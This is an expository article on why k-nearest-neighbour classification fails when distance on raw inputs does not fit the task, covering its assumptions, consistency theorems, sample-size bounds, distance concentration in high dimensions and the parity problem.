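# Why nearest-neighbour classification fails when distance on the raw input does not match the task

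## How nearest-neighbour classification works and what it assumes

Nearest-neighbour classification is a method in statistics and machine learning that labels a new input by copying the labels of the most similar stored examples. For example, a clinic might hold the measurements and confirmed diagnoses of a thousand earlier patients. For a new patient, the method finds the few records with the closest measurements and returns the diagnosis most of them share. It fits no equation to the data and needs almost no training. Its answers depend on the stored examples and on the distance used to compare them with the new input. The distance often causes errors, particularly when it is computed on the raw input, meaning the data as recorded, such as pixel values, word counts or a list of film titles.

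Fix and Hodges first treated nearest-neighbour classification formally in *Discriminatory Analysis*, a 1951 report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart made it famous in 1967 by proving a bound on its error when data are unlimited.

### The rule

Suppose there are n training examples, each an input with a label of 0 or 1. The user picks a distance d and a number k, usually small and odd. To label a new input x, the query, the k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier takes four steps:

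1. Compute the distance d from x to every training input.
2. Sort the training examples from nearest to farthest.
3. Keep the first k.
4. Output whichever label the majority of those k examples carry.

With k = 1, the rule is called 1-NN and copies the label of the closest example. With two possible labels, an odd k prevents tied votes. Two training inputs can still be equally far from x, which happens often with word counts. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, give every training example a random priority and use it to break these distance ties.

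Labels are often noisy, and a larger k averages out more of the noise, but it also brings in examples farther from x, whose labels may have little to do with x. When k = n, every query gets the same answer, the most common label in the whole collection.

The rule uses distances only to sort the training examples. Squaring every distance, or multiplying them all by ten, does not change the order, so it does not change any prediction. In a second report under the same title, *Discriminatory Analysis* (1952), Fix and Hodges pointed out that the distance function need not be a metric, since it only has to determine which of two points is closer to a third. Even badly inaccurate distance values do no harm as long as they put the right examples first.

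A drawback of using distances only to rank examples is that the nearest one gets a full vote however far away it is. Chen and Shah trace the idea of classifying by the closest match to Alhazen's *Book of Optics*, written in the early eleventh century. Alhazen's version allowed for rejecting an object too unlike anything seen before, an option the standard k-NN rule lacks.

### Metrics, label probabilities and the lowest possible error

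A metric is a distance with three properties. It is symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). It is zero only between identical points. It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so going through a third point never makes the trip shorter. A pseudometric is also symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be zero between different points. For example, if the distance between two people is the difference in their ages, two people born on the same day are at distance zero.

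Two patients with identical measurements can have different diagnoses, so even someone who knows everything about how the data arise may not be certain of an input's label. The label probability function, η(x), is the probability that an input x has label 1. The best possible classifier answers 1 where η(x) is at least one half and 0 elsewhere. It errs at x with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and the average of this probability over all inputs is the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could reach on the problem. For example, where η(x) = 0.9, answering 1 is wrong one time in ten and answering 0 is wrong nine times in ten. Biau and Devroye (2015), in *Lectures on the Nearest Neighbor Method*, measure k-NN against the Bayes error, and the theorems in the next section are also stated relative to it.

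The Bayes error depends on what the inputs record about each example. If they omit information that would help predict the label, the Bayes error rises, and no choice of distance or classifier can lower it.

### Distances on raw input

For images, the usual raw distance is Euclidean distance on pixels. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, and the distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. If a black picture (all values 0) contains a white vertical line (values 1) one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, because 20 go dark and 20 light up. The distance between the original and the shifted picture is therefore √40, or about 6.3. Erasing the line changes only 20 pixels, which gives a distance of √20, or about 4.5. The original picture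 is thus closer to a blank picture than to one with the same line moved by one pixel.

A common choice for text is word-count distance. It lists how many times each vocabulary word occurs in each document, then takes the Euclidean distance between the lists. This "bag of words" representation ignores word order. The distance is a metric on the lists but only a pseudometric on the documents, since different documents can have the same counts and so be at distance zero.

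Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, of either characters or whole words, needed to turn one string into another. "The drug is now approved" and "the drug is not approved" differ by one character substitution.

### Three assumptions

In *Provable benefits of representation learning*, Arora and Risteski (2017) state that nearest-neighbour classification assumes that some metric on the original data captures similarity for the task, that the labels are Lipschitz with respect to that metric, and that the data are dense enough for a new point's neighbours to be relevant to its label. Two-dimensional examples can show each condition holding and failing.

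The first assumption is that the metric matches the task. In this example, a grower records each melon's sugar content in per cent and its weight, and wants to predict whether it is ripe, which depends on sugar alone. The query melon has 12 per cent sugar and weighs 1,500 grams. The grower's records contain a ripe melon with 12 per cent sugar that weighs 1,560 grams and an unripe one with 6 per cent sugar that weighs 1,510 grams. With weight in grams, the Euclidean distance from the query is 60 to the ripe melon and about 11.7 to the unripe one, so 1-NN classifies the query as unripe. With weight in kilograms, the distances are 0.06 and about 6.0, so 1-NN classifies it as ripe. Changing the unit changes the prediction because it changes the relative importance of weight and sugar in the distance.

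Fix and Hodges gave an extreme example of this in 1952. They took two bell-shaped populations in the plane whose averages differ along the first coordinate and coincide along the second. If distance is measured only along the second coordinate, the classifier errs half the time, which is no better than chance. Measuring only along the first reduces the problem to one dimension. By their figures, with the averages two standard deviations apart and a large sample, 3-NN then errs 19.2 per cent of the time, against 15.9 per cent for the best possible rule. Among milder changes, replacing Euclidean distance with the larger of the two coordinate differences made no practical difference, but stretching one coordinate threefold relative to the other had a marked effect. They concluded that such methods, which assume little about the populations, "demand considerable judgment on the part of the statistician".

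Labels are Lipschitz if their probability η(x) changes slowly with distance. Formally, there is a constant c such that |η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ c · d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs. For example, if the inputs lie in a square with sides of length 1 and η(x) equals the horizontal coordinate of x, the condition holds with c = 1, and a neighbour 0.05 away has a label probability within 0.05 of the query's. If the same square is instead coloured as a chessboard with cells 0.01 wide, where every point on black has label 1 and every point on white has label 0, no finite c satisfies the condition, because η jumps between 0 and 1 over an arbitrarily small distance at each edge. A neighbour 0.05 away is then several cells from the query, and its label matches the query's only about half the time.

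The Lipschitz condition is stricter than the method needs. If the left half of the square has label 0 and the right half label 1, the jump at the dividing line again means that no c satisfies the condition. Yet 1-NN does well, because when every query has a training example within 0.05, it can make mistakes only within 0.05 of the line. Chen and Shah make the related point that η may fluctuate wildly near x and x will still be easy to classify if η stays above one half throughout. The method does badly when labels keep changing over distances shorter than the distance between a query and its neighbours.

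The third assumption, dense data, concerns that gap. In the earlier square, where η rises steadily from left to right, the best possible classifier errs 10 per cent of the time on a query at horizontal position 0.9. If the closest training example is at 0.88, its label is 1 with probability 0.88, and copying it is wrong about 20 per cent of the time. If all the training examples lie towards the left and the closest is at 0.2, copying its label is wrong 74 per cent of the time. The metric suits the task and the labels are equally smooth in both cases, but in the second no training example is near the query.

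The density of training examples can vary within one problem. Chen and Shah illustrate this with data from a bell curve, where most training examples fall near the middle and even the nearest neighbours of a query far out in the tail are not close to it.

The three assumptions depend on one another. Doubling every distance halves c without changing any prediction, so the size of c is not meaningful by itself. The product of c and the distance to the neighbours limits the added error at a given query, so widely spaced examples are adequate only when labels change slowly. A poor metric tends to make this product large, either by increasing c or by placing the neighbours too far away.

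### Three sentences

Word-count distance can place a sentence closer to one with a different label than to one with the same label. Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence reports a dog biting a person (label 1) or a person biting a dog (label 0). The sentences are "the dog bit the man", "the man bit the dog", and "a hound sank its teeth into some fellow", which paraphrases the first. Their word counts are as follows.

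| Sentence | the | dog | bit | man | a, hound, sank, its, teeth, into, some, fellow | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog bit the man | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 each | 1 |
| the man bit the dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 each | 0 |
| a hound sank its teeth into some fellow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 each | 1 |

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical counts, so the distance between them is zero. The squared differences between "the dog bit the man" and its paraphrase are 4 for "the" and 1 each for "dog", "bit", "man" and the eight words that only the paraphrase contains. They add up to 15, so the distance is √15, or about 3.9. If "the dog bit the man" is the query and the other two sentences are the stored examples, 1-NN copies the label of "the man bit the dog" and gets the answer wrong. Even "the man sold the boat" is closer to the query than the paraphrase is, at a distance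 of 2, although it involves neither dogs nor biting.

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same word counts, so the distance between them is zero. If their labels are opposite, they break the Lipschitz condition for every c, because c times zero is zero. No other classifier that uses only the counts can tell them apart either, because the counts don't record who bit whom.

A Lipschitz condition allows inputs that are far apart to share a label, so the distant paraphrase does not violate it. But if every new wording of the same event is far from the old ones, the collection needs separate examples of each wording to be dense enough for a query to have a useful neighbour. The counts still contain the words a better method would need here, "hound" and "teeth", but the distance treats "hound" and "boat" as equally different from "dog".

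Edit distance only partly solves this problem. Turning "the dog bit the man" into "the man bit the dog" takes two word substitutions, so the two sentences are no longer at distance zero. But reaching the paraphrase takes eight edits, so 1-NN still copies the wrong label.

A better distance could come from a representation, also called an embedding, which is the vector that a learned function, the encoder, assigns to an input. The classifier then measures distance between these vectors instead of the raw inputs. To repair the example, the encoder would have to take word order into account and place "the dog bit the man" closer to "a hound sank its teeth into some fellow" than to "the man bit the dog". The exact distances would not matter, because k-NN uses only their ranking. The encoder would also have to do this for new sentences, or it would amount to a list of known paraphrases. Arora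 and Risteski describe such a map as necessarily many-to-one, since pictures of different people, with no pixel-level similarity, may all map to a representation expressing that the picture contains a face with glasses. Distance between representations is therefore in general a pseudometric on the raw inputs, meaning that it may be zero between different sentences, as word-count distance is. This does no harm when sentences with the same representation should get the same label.

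Which sentences should count as close depends on the task. An editor sorting news items into animal stories and finance stories would put "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" in the same group, so a word-count distance of zero between them is correct.

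## What the theorems guarantee and how much data they need

### Guarantees with unlimited data

Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, as the number of training examples, n, grows without limit, the error of 1-NN settles at no more than twice the Bayes error. As n grows, the nearest neighbour of a query x moves closer to x, and its label probability approaches η(x). The neighbour's label and the query's true label then behave like two tosses of the same biased coin, so they disagree with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). This is at most twice min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), the error of the best possible classifier at x. Where η(x) = 0.9, the best classifier errs 10 per cent of the time and 1-NN errs 18 per cent of the time.

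Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014) note in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* that Cover and Hart assumed that at every x either η is continuous or x recurs with positive probability. In Euclidean space the factor of two holds without this condition, so it covers even the chessboard with cells 0.01 wide. The Bayes error there is zero, so the error of 1-NN must also fall to zero as examples are added, although no constant c makes the labels Lipschitz. But it falls slowly. With a million examples spread evenly over the square, the nearest is on average about 0.0005 from the query, and about 6 per cent of the time it lies in a cell of the other colour.

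A larger fixed k brings the limiting error rate closer to the Bayes error. Biau and Devroye consider a case where every input has a 1 per cent chance of carrying the less likely label, so the Bayes error is 1 per cent. In the limit, 1-NN errs about 2 per cent of the time, 3-NN about 1.03 per cent and 5-NN about 1.001 per cent.

In general, k must grow with n for k-NN to reach the Bayes error. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that k-NN in Euclidean space is universally consistent, meaning that its expected error converges to the Bayes error for every distribution of inputs and labels. The theorem requires k to grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. The growing k averages out label noise, and the shrinking k/n keeps the neighbours close to the query. Setting k near √n meets both requirements. Because the theorem covers every distribution, η need not be Lipschitz or even continuous.

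Collins, Kumari and Pestov (2020) point out in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* that the result extends to every norm on a finite list of features. A norm measures the length of a vector, and the distance between two inputs is the length of their difference. Any two norms on the same features are within a constant factor of each other, so examples that get arbitrarily close to a query under one also do so under the other. Recording the melons' weight in grams instead of kilograms changes the norm, but with enough melons in the records both norms lead to the best possible predictions. If k-NN does worse with one norm than with another, the cause is a shortage of data.

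Pestov (2011), in *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse*, showed that consistency is weak evidence of a good distance. One can pack all the features of an input into a single number, by a rule that need not preserve closeness, and k-NN on that number is still universally consistent, meaning that it reaches the Bayes error with unlimited data. One such rule interleaves decimal digits, turning the point (0.4999, 0.1000) into 0.41909090. The point (0.5000, 0.1000), only 0.0001 away, becomes 0.51000000, while (0.4200, 0.1000), about 0.08 away, becomes 0.41200000. After packing, the farther of these two points is about thirteen times closer to the original point than the nearer one is.

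Pestov also proved that the classifier stays consistent when the neighbours are only approximate. The search may return any k examples within a fixed multiple of the distance to the true kth neighbour, even if an adversary picks them. The result requires the data to have a density and k to grow faster than log n but slower than n.

### Metrics under which unlimited data do not help

The guarantee fails for some metrics. Collins and colleagues reproduce an example by David Preiss in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of Euclidean space. The inputs form a kind of tree. Each branching point is a single input with label 0 that recurs with positive probability. Many branches leave it in mutually perpendicular directions, and the inputs with label 1 lie at the far ends. Each far end is closer to the branching point than to the neighbouring branches. There are so many branches that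 each carries far less probability than the point they leave from. Any ball around an input with label 1, however small, therefore has most of its probability on inputs with label 0. The Bayes error is zero, yet k-NN predicts 0 for almost every input with label 1 along a suitable sequence of growing sample sizes.

The neighbours in such examples come arbitrarily close to the query, but Györfi, Pestov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* that closeness alone is not enough. In a finite-dimensional normed space, geometry limits how often one training example can be a neighbour, but that limit does not hold for Preiss's branching points. Other learning rules, such as Proto-NN, still work. Proto-NN divides the space into cells around a set of unlabelled reference points and averages the labels in each cell, so a single example cannot influence queries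 outside its own cell.

Pestov (2026), in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension*, determined exactly which metrics make k-NN universally consistent, at least for complete spaces in which some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Roughly, the condition is that from any finite collection of balls one can keep some that still cover all the centres, without too many of them overlapping at any point. A space also qualifies if it is a countable union of pieces that each have this property. The same condition decides whether Cover and Hart's factor of two holds. k-NN can fail even when each input is a single number. Pestov showed that the real line has a metric under which it fails, although points close together in that metric are also close in the ordinary sense, and vice versa.

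These failures can occur only when there are infinitely many possible inputs, and digital data have finitely many. For example, there are about 10^1,888 possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. With unlimited data, a query's nearest neighbours would eventually all be exact copies of it, as Chaudhuri and Dasgupta observe for any finite set of inputs. Every true metric on such pictures is therefore consistent, but no one will ever collect enough pictures to benefit, so what matters in practice is how fast the error falls.

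### A bound for a finite number of examples

If the labels are Lipschitz, we can bound the error of 1-NN at any sample size. The derivation follows Cesa-Bianchi's *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor* (2024). Below, d is the number of dimensions and ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance between x and x′.

1. Let x′ be the training input nearest to the query x. The classifier errs when their labels differ, which happens with probability η(x)(1 − η(x′)) + (1 − η(x))η(x′).
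2. Because the labels are Lipschitz, η(x′) differs from η(x) by at most c‖x − x′‖. Replacing η(x′) with η(x) in both products therefore changes their sum by at most c‖x − x′‖, so the error at x is at most 2η(x)(1 − η(x)) + c‖x − x′‖.
3. The term 2η(x)(1 − η(x)) is at most twice the error of the best classifier at x. Averaging over queries and training sets gives:

expected error of 1-NN ≤ 2 × Bayes error + c × expected distance to the nearest training example.

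We still need to bound the expected distance. We assume every input lies in the cube [−1, 1]^d and divide this cube into (2/ε)^d smaller cubes of side length ε.

4. If the query's small cube contains a training example, the nearest example is at most ε√d away, the length of the small cube's diagonal. If the small cube is empty, the nearest example can be as far away as 2√d, the diagonal of the whole cube.
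5. Take a small cube that holds a share p of the probability. The chance that it contains the query but none of the n training examples is p(1 − p)^n, which never exceeds 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. Summing over all the small cubes, the query lands in an empty one with probability at most (2/ε)^d/(en).
6. The expected distance is therefore at most √d · (ε + (2/(en)) · (2/ε)^d). Shrinking ε reduces the first term but leaves more cubes empty, which raises the second. Setting ε = 2n^(−1/(d+1)) balances them and gives at most 4√d · n^(−1/(d+1)).

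The complete bound is:

expected error of 1-NN ≤ 2 × Bayes error + 4c√d · n^(−1/(d+1)).

The last term reflects all three assumptions. The factor c represents the smoothness of the labels, 4√d · n^(−1/(d+1)) represents the density of the data, and the metric affects both. Changing the metric can even change how many dimensions matter.

With c = 1, the last term falls to 0.1 when n = (40√d)^(d+1). The required number of examples grows rapidly with d.

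| Dimensions d | Examples needed for an added error of 0.1, with c = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 |
| 2 | about 180,000 |
| 5 | about 5 × 10^11 |
| 10 | about 10^23 |

For a 28 by 28 picture, which has 784 pixel values, the formula gives a required sample size with 2,394 digits. Doubling c multiplies the required sample size by 2^(d+1), which is 8 in two dimensions and 2,048 in ten.

The table also shows how much a badly chosen metric can increase the number of examples the bound requires. Suppose each input has ten coordinates and the label probability depends on only one of them, with c = 1. Measuring distance on that coordinate alone makes the problem one-dimensional, and 1,600 examples are enough. With Euclidean distance on all ten coordinates, the labels are just as smooth and the Bayes error is the same, but the bound requires 10^23 examples. The nine irrelevant coordinates still affect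 which examples count as near.

These figures are upper limits, and many problems need far fewer examples. In the square [−1, 1]², the nearest of n evenly spread examples lies about 1/√n from a typical query, so roughly 100 examples bring the expected distance down to 0.1, compared with the 180,000 in the table. The same calculation for the ten-dimensional cube gives more than two trillion. The bound is looser because it has to cover every possible distribution of inputs. Chen and Shah caution that smoothness constants such as c are typically difficult to estimate from real data, so a practitioner can seldom use the theory to decide how many examples to collect.

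### No other method escapes the worst case

No better analysis or classifier can remove the exponential growth if the only assumption is that the labels are Lipschitz. For every learning rule, there is a problem on the unit cube [0, 1]^d with c-Lipschitz labels and zero Bayes error on which the rule's expected error stays at one quarter or more until the number of examples exceeds (c + 1)^d/2. Simon (2017) proves this in *Theorie des maschinellen Lernens*, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the same result in chapter 19 of *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014).

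The proof places the inputs on a grid with spacing 1/c, which has (c + 1)^d points. At this spacing, neighbouring points can have different labels without violating the Lipschitz condition, so every labelling of the grid is allowed. If each label is chosen by a fair coin toss, training data that covers at most half of the points gives no information about the labels of the others. At least half of the queries fall on those other points, and the learner gets half of these queries wrong on average, so its average error is at least one quarter. Since this is an average over all labellings, the error must be at least one quarter for at least one of them.

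With c = 9, the grid has ten points along each side. In ten dimensions, any learner can need more than five billion examples to get its error below one quarter, even though the labels contain no noise. With c = 1, the grid is just the corners of the cube, and the threshold is 512 examples in ten dimensions and about 524,000 in twenty. One labelling of the corners is parity, in which changing any single coordinate flips the label.

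The upper and lower bounds are far apart, but both grow exponentially with d. For c = 1, ten dimensions and an added error of one quarter, Simon's version of the upper bound requires about 10^15 examples, while the lower bound rules out only sample sizes of 512 or fewer. The lower bound applies to neural networks and decision trees as well as k-NN, so a method that succeeds with less data must be using some further regularity in the problem, and a metric that fits the task is one way to supply that regularity.

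### Two ways for a distance to fail

A distance can fail by treating inputs that need different labels as identical. For example, the word-count distance between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" is zero. If half of the sentences with these counts describe a dog biting a person, k-NN errs on half of them, however many examples it has. Stone's theorem still applies to the counts, but the Bayes error is higher for the counts than for the sentences. Fix and Hodges' classifier that used only the uninformative coordinate failed in this way, and its error would have stayed at one half with any amount of data.

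A distance can also give every pair of different inputs a nonzero distance but still place the useful examples too far from the query. Pixel distance between pictures, weight in grams for melons and edit distance between sentences all do this. More data fixes the problem, because an example similar enough to the query in every respect eventually appears, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

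There is no sharp boundary between the two failures, because a distance can give relevant information very little weight without ignoring it. Suppose one coordinate determines the label, and the distance gives it one tenth of the weight it gives each of the d − 1 irrelevant coordinates. A ball around the query then extends ten times farther along the relevant coordinate than along any other. If the data are evenly spread, keeping the neighbours as close along the relevant coordinate as they would be with equal weights takes about 10^(d−1) times as many examples, or ten times as many in two dimensions and a billion times as many in ten. If the relevant coordinate has zero weight, no number of examples is enough.

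Plotting the error against the amount of data can help tell the failures apart. The error levels off when the distance has merged inputs, but keeps falling when the neighbours are only far away. In high dimensions it may fall too slowly to see, so a plateau over a realistic range of sample sizes does not prove that the distance has merged anything.

### Data that vary in few directions

In the worst cases above, the inputs are spread through the whole cube, which is rare in real data. For example, pictures of a rigid object on a turntable, taken under fixed light, have an intrinsic dimension of one because they depend only on the turntable's angle, however many pixels each picture has.

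Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that k-NN benefits from such structure automatically. In this paper, data have dimension d near x if doubling the radius of a small ball around x multiplies the probability that a data point falls inside it by about 2^d. Data on a flat or gently curved d-dimensional surface fit this definition, however many features are recorded. So do data in which each input has at most d nonzero features. Only the dimension near the query matters, so the dimension can be low in one region and high in another.

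The theorem concerns regression, in which k-NN predicts a number by averaging its neighbours' values. It is also relevant to classification, because averaging labels of 0 and 1 gives an estimate of η(x), and the k-NN classifier predicts 1 when this estimate is above one half. The estimate has two sources of error. Averaging k noisy labels leaves a squared error of about 1/k. The distance to the k neighbours, about (k/n)^(1/d), adds a squared error of about (k/n)^(2/d) if η is Lipschitz. The two errors are equal when k is about n^(2/(2+d)), which gives a total squared error of about n^(−2/(2+d)). Kpotufe showed that choosing k separately for each query, by comparing 1/k with the squared distance to the kth neighbour, comes close to this rate without knowing d.

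Ignoring constants, estimating η(x) to within 0.1 requires about 10^(d+2) examples, where d is the intrinsic dimension. That is 10,000 examples for d = 2 and a trillion for d = 10. If pictures varied in 784 independent directions, they would require 10^786. Low intrinsic dimension therefore makes some otherwise impossible problems easy, but ten dimensions still require a lot of data. Kpotufe also proved a matching lower bound for any metric space in which the probability inside balls grows in this way, so no other method can improve on the rate if it can assume only that η is Lipschitz. Low intrinsic dimension helps little unless the labels also change slowly along the directions in which the data vary.

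Chaudhuri and Dasgupta measure smoothness by probability instead of distance. The k nearest neighbours of x lie in a ball that contains about k/n of the probability, so Chaudhuri and Dasgupta limit how much η can change over such a ball. Their condition is |η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L · μ^α, where μ is the probability of drawing an input closer to x than x′ is, and L and α are constants. Unlike c, the constants L and α stay the same when all distances are rescaled. The condition also suits data that are crowded in one region and sparse in another, where a single c describes neither region well.

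Under this condition, k-NN can disagree with the best classifier mainly at inputs where η(x) is within about 1/√k + L(k/n)^α of one half. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta prove a lower bound of a similar form, so this description is close to exact. With the best choice of k, the width of the uncertain zone around one half shrinks as n^(−α/(2α+1)). For Lipschitz labels and evenly spread data in d dimensions, a ball of radius r holds a probability of about r^d, so α = 1/d. A metric that fits the task makes α larger. In the earlier example with one relevant coordinate out of ten, α is 1 for distance on the relevant coordinate alone and 1/10 for distance on all ten. Ignoring constants again, a width of 0.1 takes about 1,000 examples with the first distance and a trillion with the second.

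Data are also easier to classify when few inputs have an η(x) near one half. *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin* (Yang, Shafaei and Lan, 2026) assumes that the probability of finding η(x) within t of one half is at most α · exp(−γ/t^β) for positive constants α, β and γ, which makes inputs extremely rare near the decision boundary. It proves that, for Lipschitz labels, the error above the Bayes error shrinks as exp(−C · n^(β/(β+2+d))), where d is the intrinsic dimension and C is a constant. Earlier results under weaker conditions showed this error shrinking only as a power of n. Higher dimension still slows the improvement. With β = 1 and d = 10, the exponent of n is 1/13, so doubling C · n^(1/13) takes 8,192 times as many examples.

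The best k may also vary from one part of a data set to another. Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) choose k separately for each query in *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification*, using more neighbours where labels are noisy. Their guarantees depend on a local quantity called the "advantage" and need much weaker conditions than Lipschitz labels. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as k-NN with the best single k, and sometimes better.

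### When all distances become similar

A common argument against nearest neighbours in high dimensions is that a query's nearest and farthest examples become almost equally distant from it as the number of dimensions grows. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues showed that this happens under broad conditions. They observed it in real and synthetic data with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

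When coordinates are independent, the squared distance between two random points is a sum of d independent terms, one per coordinate. Its average grows in proportion to d, but its typical deviation from the average grows only as √d, so the relative deviation shrinks as 1/√d. For points spread evenly over the unit cube, the typical deviation is 84 per cent of the average in two dimensions, 17 per cent in 50 and about 4 per cent in 784. Beyer and colleagues' general condition is that the relative deviation tends to zero. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) gives an average-case version, in which the nearest distance approaches the mean distance instead of the largest.

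Distances concentrate well before the limit. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports a simulation with 10,000 random points in the 50-dimensional unit cube. The median distance from a query to its nearest neighbour was 1.97, while two random points were on average 2.87 apart. The nearest of 10,000 examples was more than two thirds as far away as an example picked at random. This is the same shortage of nearby examples that the finite-sample bound describes. With c = 1, a distance of 1.97 makes the bound on the error of 1-NN larger than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

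k-NN does not fail on every data set with many features. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that k-NN classifiers remain reasonably accurate on high-dimensional data, where full concentration of distances would reduce them to random guessing. It gives as one reason the low intrinsic dimension of many practical data sets. Features that depend on one another do not average out as independent ones do. In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, Durrant and Kabán proved a converse to the theorem of Beyer and colleagues to establish when nearest neighbours stay meaningful in any number of dimensions, and applied it to linear latent variable models, in which each recorded feature is a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise.

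In a simple case of such a model, each of 1,000 features equals the same hidden quantity z plus independent noise of variance s². The squared distance between two inputs is then close to 1,000 × ((z − z′)² + 2s²). Adding more features multiplies all the squared distances by about the same factor, so inputs with similar z remain relatively closer than inputs with different z. If only one of the 1,000 features contained z and the rest were noise, the contribution of z would be a negligible part of the total.

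k-NN uses only the order of distances, which may survive even when the distances concentrate. A nearest example at distance 100 with all the others at 101 works as well as one at distance 1, provided that noise does not change their order. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) describes simulations of noisy data in which the relative difference between near and far points went to zero as the dimension grew. In some of these settings, the point nearest to the noisy query was still the correct neighbour with high probability.

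Classification is easier still, because the neighbours only need to have the right label. If the data form well-separated clusters and each cluster has one label, any example from the query's cluster gives the right answer, even if distances within the cluster are nearly equal and the closest example is a matter of chance. Chen and Shah describe such guarantees for time series, product recommendations and medical images. The number of examples needed depends on the number of clusters and the amount of noise. The clusters must be far enough apart in the chosen distance that most of the query's nearest examples come from its own cluster.

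## Tasks in which the closest example has the wrong label

k-NN works on well-separated clusters because most of a query's neighbours share its label. In some tasks with very simple rules, the examples closest to a query on the raw input all have a different label from it. Two much-studied cases are the parity of a string of bits and addition on a clock face.

### Parity

The parity task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. We can measure the distance between two strings by counting the positions at which they differ. Euclidean distance is the square root of this count, so it ranks strings in the same order. Changing one bit adds or removes a 1, which flips the label. Two strings therefore have the same label if they differ at an even number of positions, and opposite labels if they differ at an odd number.

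Suppose each string of 10 bits is labelled by whether it has an odd or even number of 1s, and we know the labels of a random half of the 1,024 strings. Each remaining string has ten neighbours that differ from it in one bit, all with the opposite label, and the chance that we know none of their labels is about one in a thousand. 1-NN is therefore wrong on about 99.9 per cent of the remaining strings, whereas random guessing would be wrong on about half.

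When the strings are longer, the labelled examples are farther apart. There are about 10^15 strings of 50 bits, and with a million labelled examples, the nearest one to a new string is typically eight or nine bits away. Its label is right if the distance is eight and wrong if it is nine, and which of the two occurs is random. 1-NN is right about 42 per cent of the time, which is no better than a coin toss.

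Parity satisfies the Lipschitz condition with c = 1, but the condition does not restrict the labels, because any two different strings are at least 1 apart. Given one labelled string, we could label every other string from its distance to that one, copying the label if the distance is even and reversing it if the distance is odd. k-NN cannot do this because it uses distances only to rank the examples.

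A larger k gives erratic results. In the 50-bit example, k = 45 includes roughly the examples up to distance 11, most of them at exactly 11, so the vote is almost always wrong. With k = 151, the neighbours extend to distance 12 and the vote is almost always right. Tuning k on held-out strings could therefore solve the task, but only because every bit affects the label. If the label is instead the parity of some unknown 25 of the 50 bits, the strings at any given distance split almost evenly between the two labels, so with a million examples no k does noticeably better than chance.

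### How many examples local classifiers need

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, showed that parity also defeats a more flexible kind of classifier. A Gaussian-kernel classifier computes

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²)

and predicts one label if f(x) is positive and the other if it is negative. Each training example xᵢ contributes a bump of width σ, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Many support vector machines have this form. The weights can be negative and can depend on the whole training set, which gives the method more freedom than a vote among neighbours.

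The parity task labels a string of d bits +1 if it has an even number of 1s and −1 if it has an odd number. Bengio and colleagues proved that a classifier based on a weighted sum of Gaussians needs at least 2^(d−1) nonzero weights to label every string correctly, if the Gaussians all have the same width and are centred on bit strings. For 50 bits, that means at least about 6 × 10^14 training examples.

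1. First take b = 0. The claim is that every weight must have the same sign as its string's label. With one bit, this is easy to check.
2. With more bits, pair each string ending in 0 with its twin, which is identical except that it ends in 1. Let their weights be α and α′. At any string ending in 0, the twin's bump is γ = exp(−1/σ²) times as high as the string's own bump, and γ lies between 0 and 1. On the strings ending in 0, f is therefore a parity classifier for d − 1 bits with weights α + γα′. If the claim holds for d − 1 bits, α + γα′ has the sign of the string's label. By the same reasoning on the other half, α′ + γα has the sign of the twin's label.
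3. If the string is even, its twin is odd, so α + γα′ > 0 and α′ + γα < 0. Both can hold only if α is positive and α′ is negative. The claim therefore holds for d bits too, and all 2^d weights are nonzero.
4. Now allow any b. Every string has the same set of distances to all the strings, so adding some fixed amount β to every weight has the same effect on the strings as adding b. Each αᵢ + β must then have the sign of its string's label. If both an even and an odd string had αᵢ = 0, β would have to be positive and negative at once. Zero weights can therefore occur only among the even strings or only among the odd ones, which leaves at least 2^(d−1) nonzero weights.

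No better bound is possible, since a positive weight on every even string and a negative b solve the task with exactly 2^(d−1) Gaussians.

Bengio and colleagues also trained a support vector machine on 4,000 strings of 15 bits. It was wrong on 90 per cent of 20,000 other strings because it behaved much like 1-NN, and slightly fewer than 90 per cent of those strings were one bit away from their nearest training example, which therefore had the opposite parity. Reversing its answers would have worked here, but not with sparser data. In all their parity experiments, the error on new strings was 50 per cent or more.

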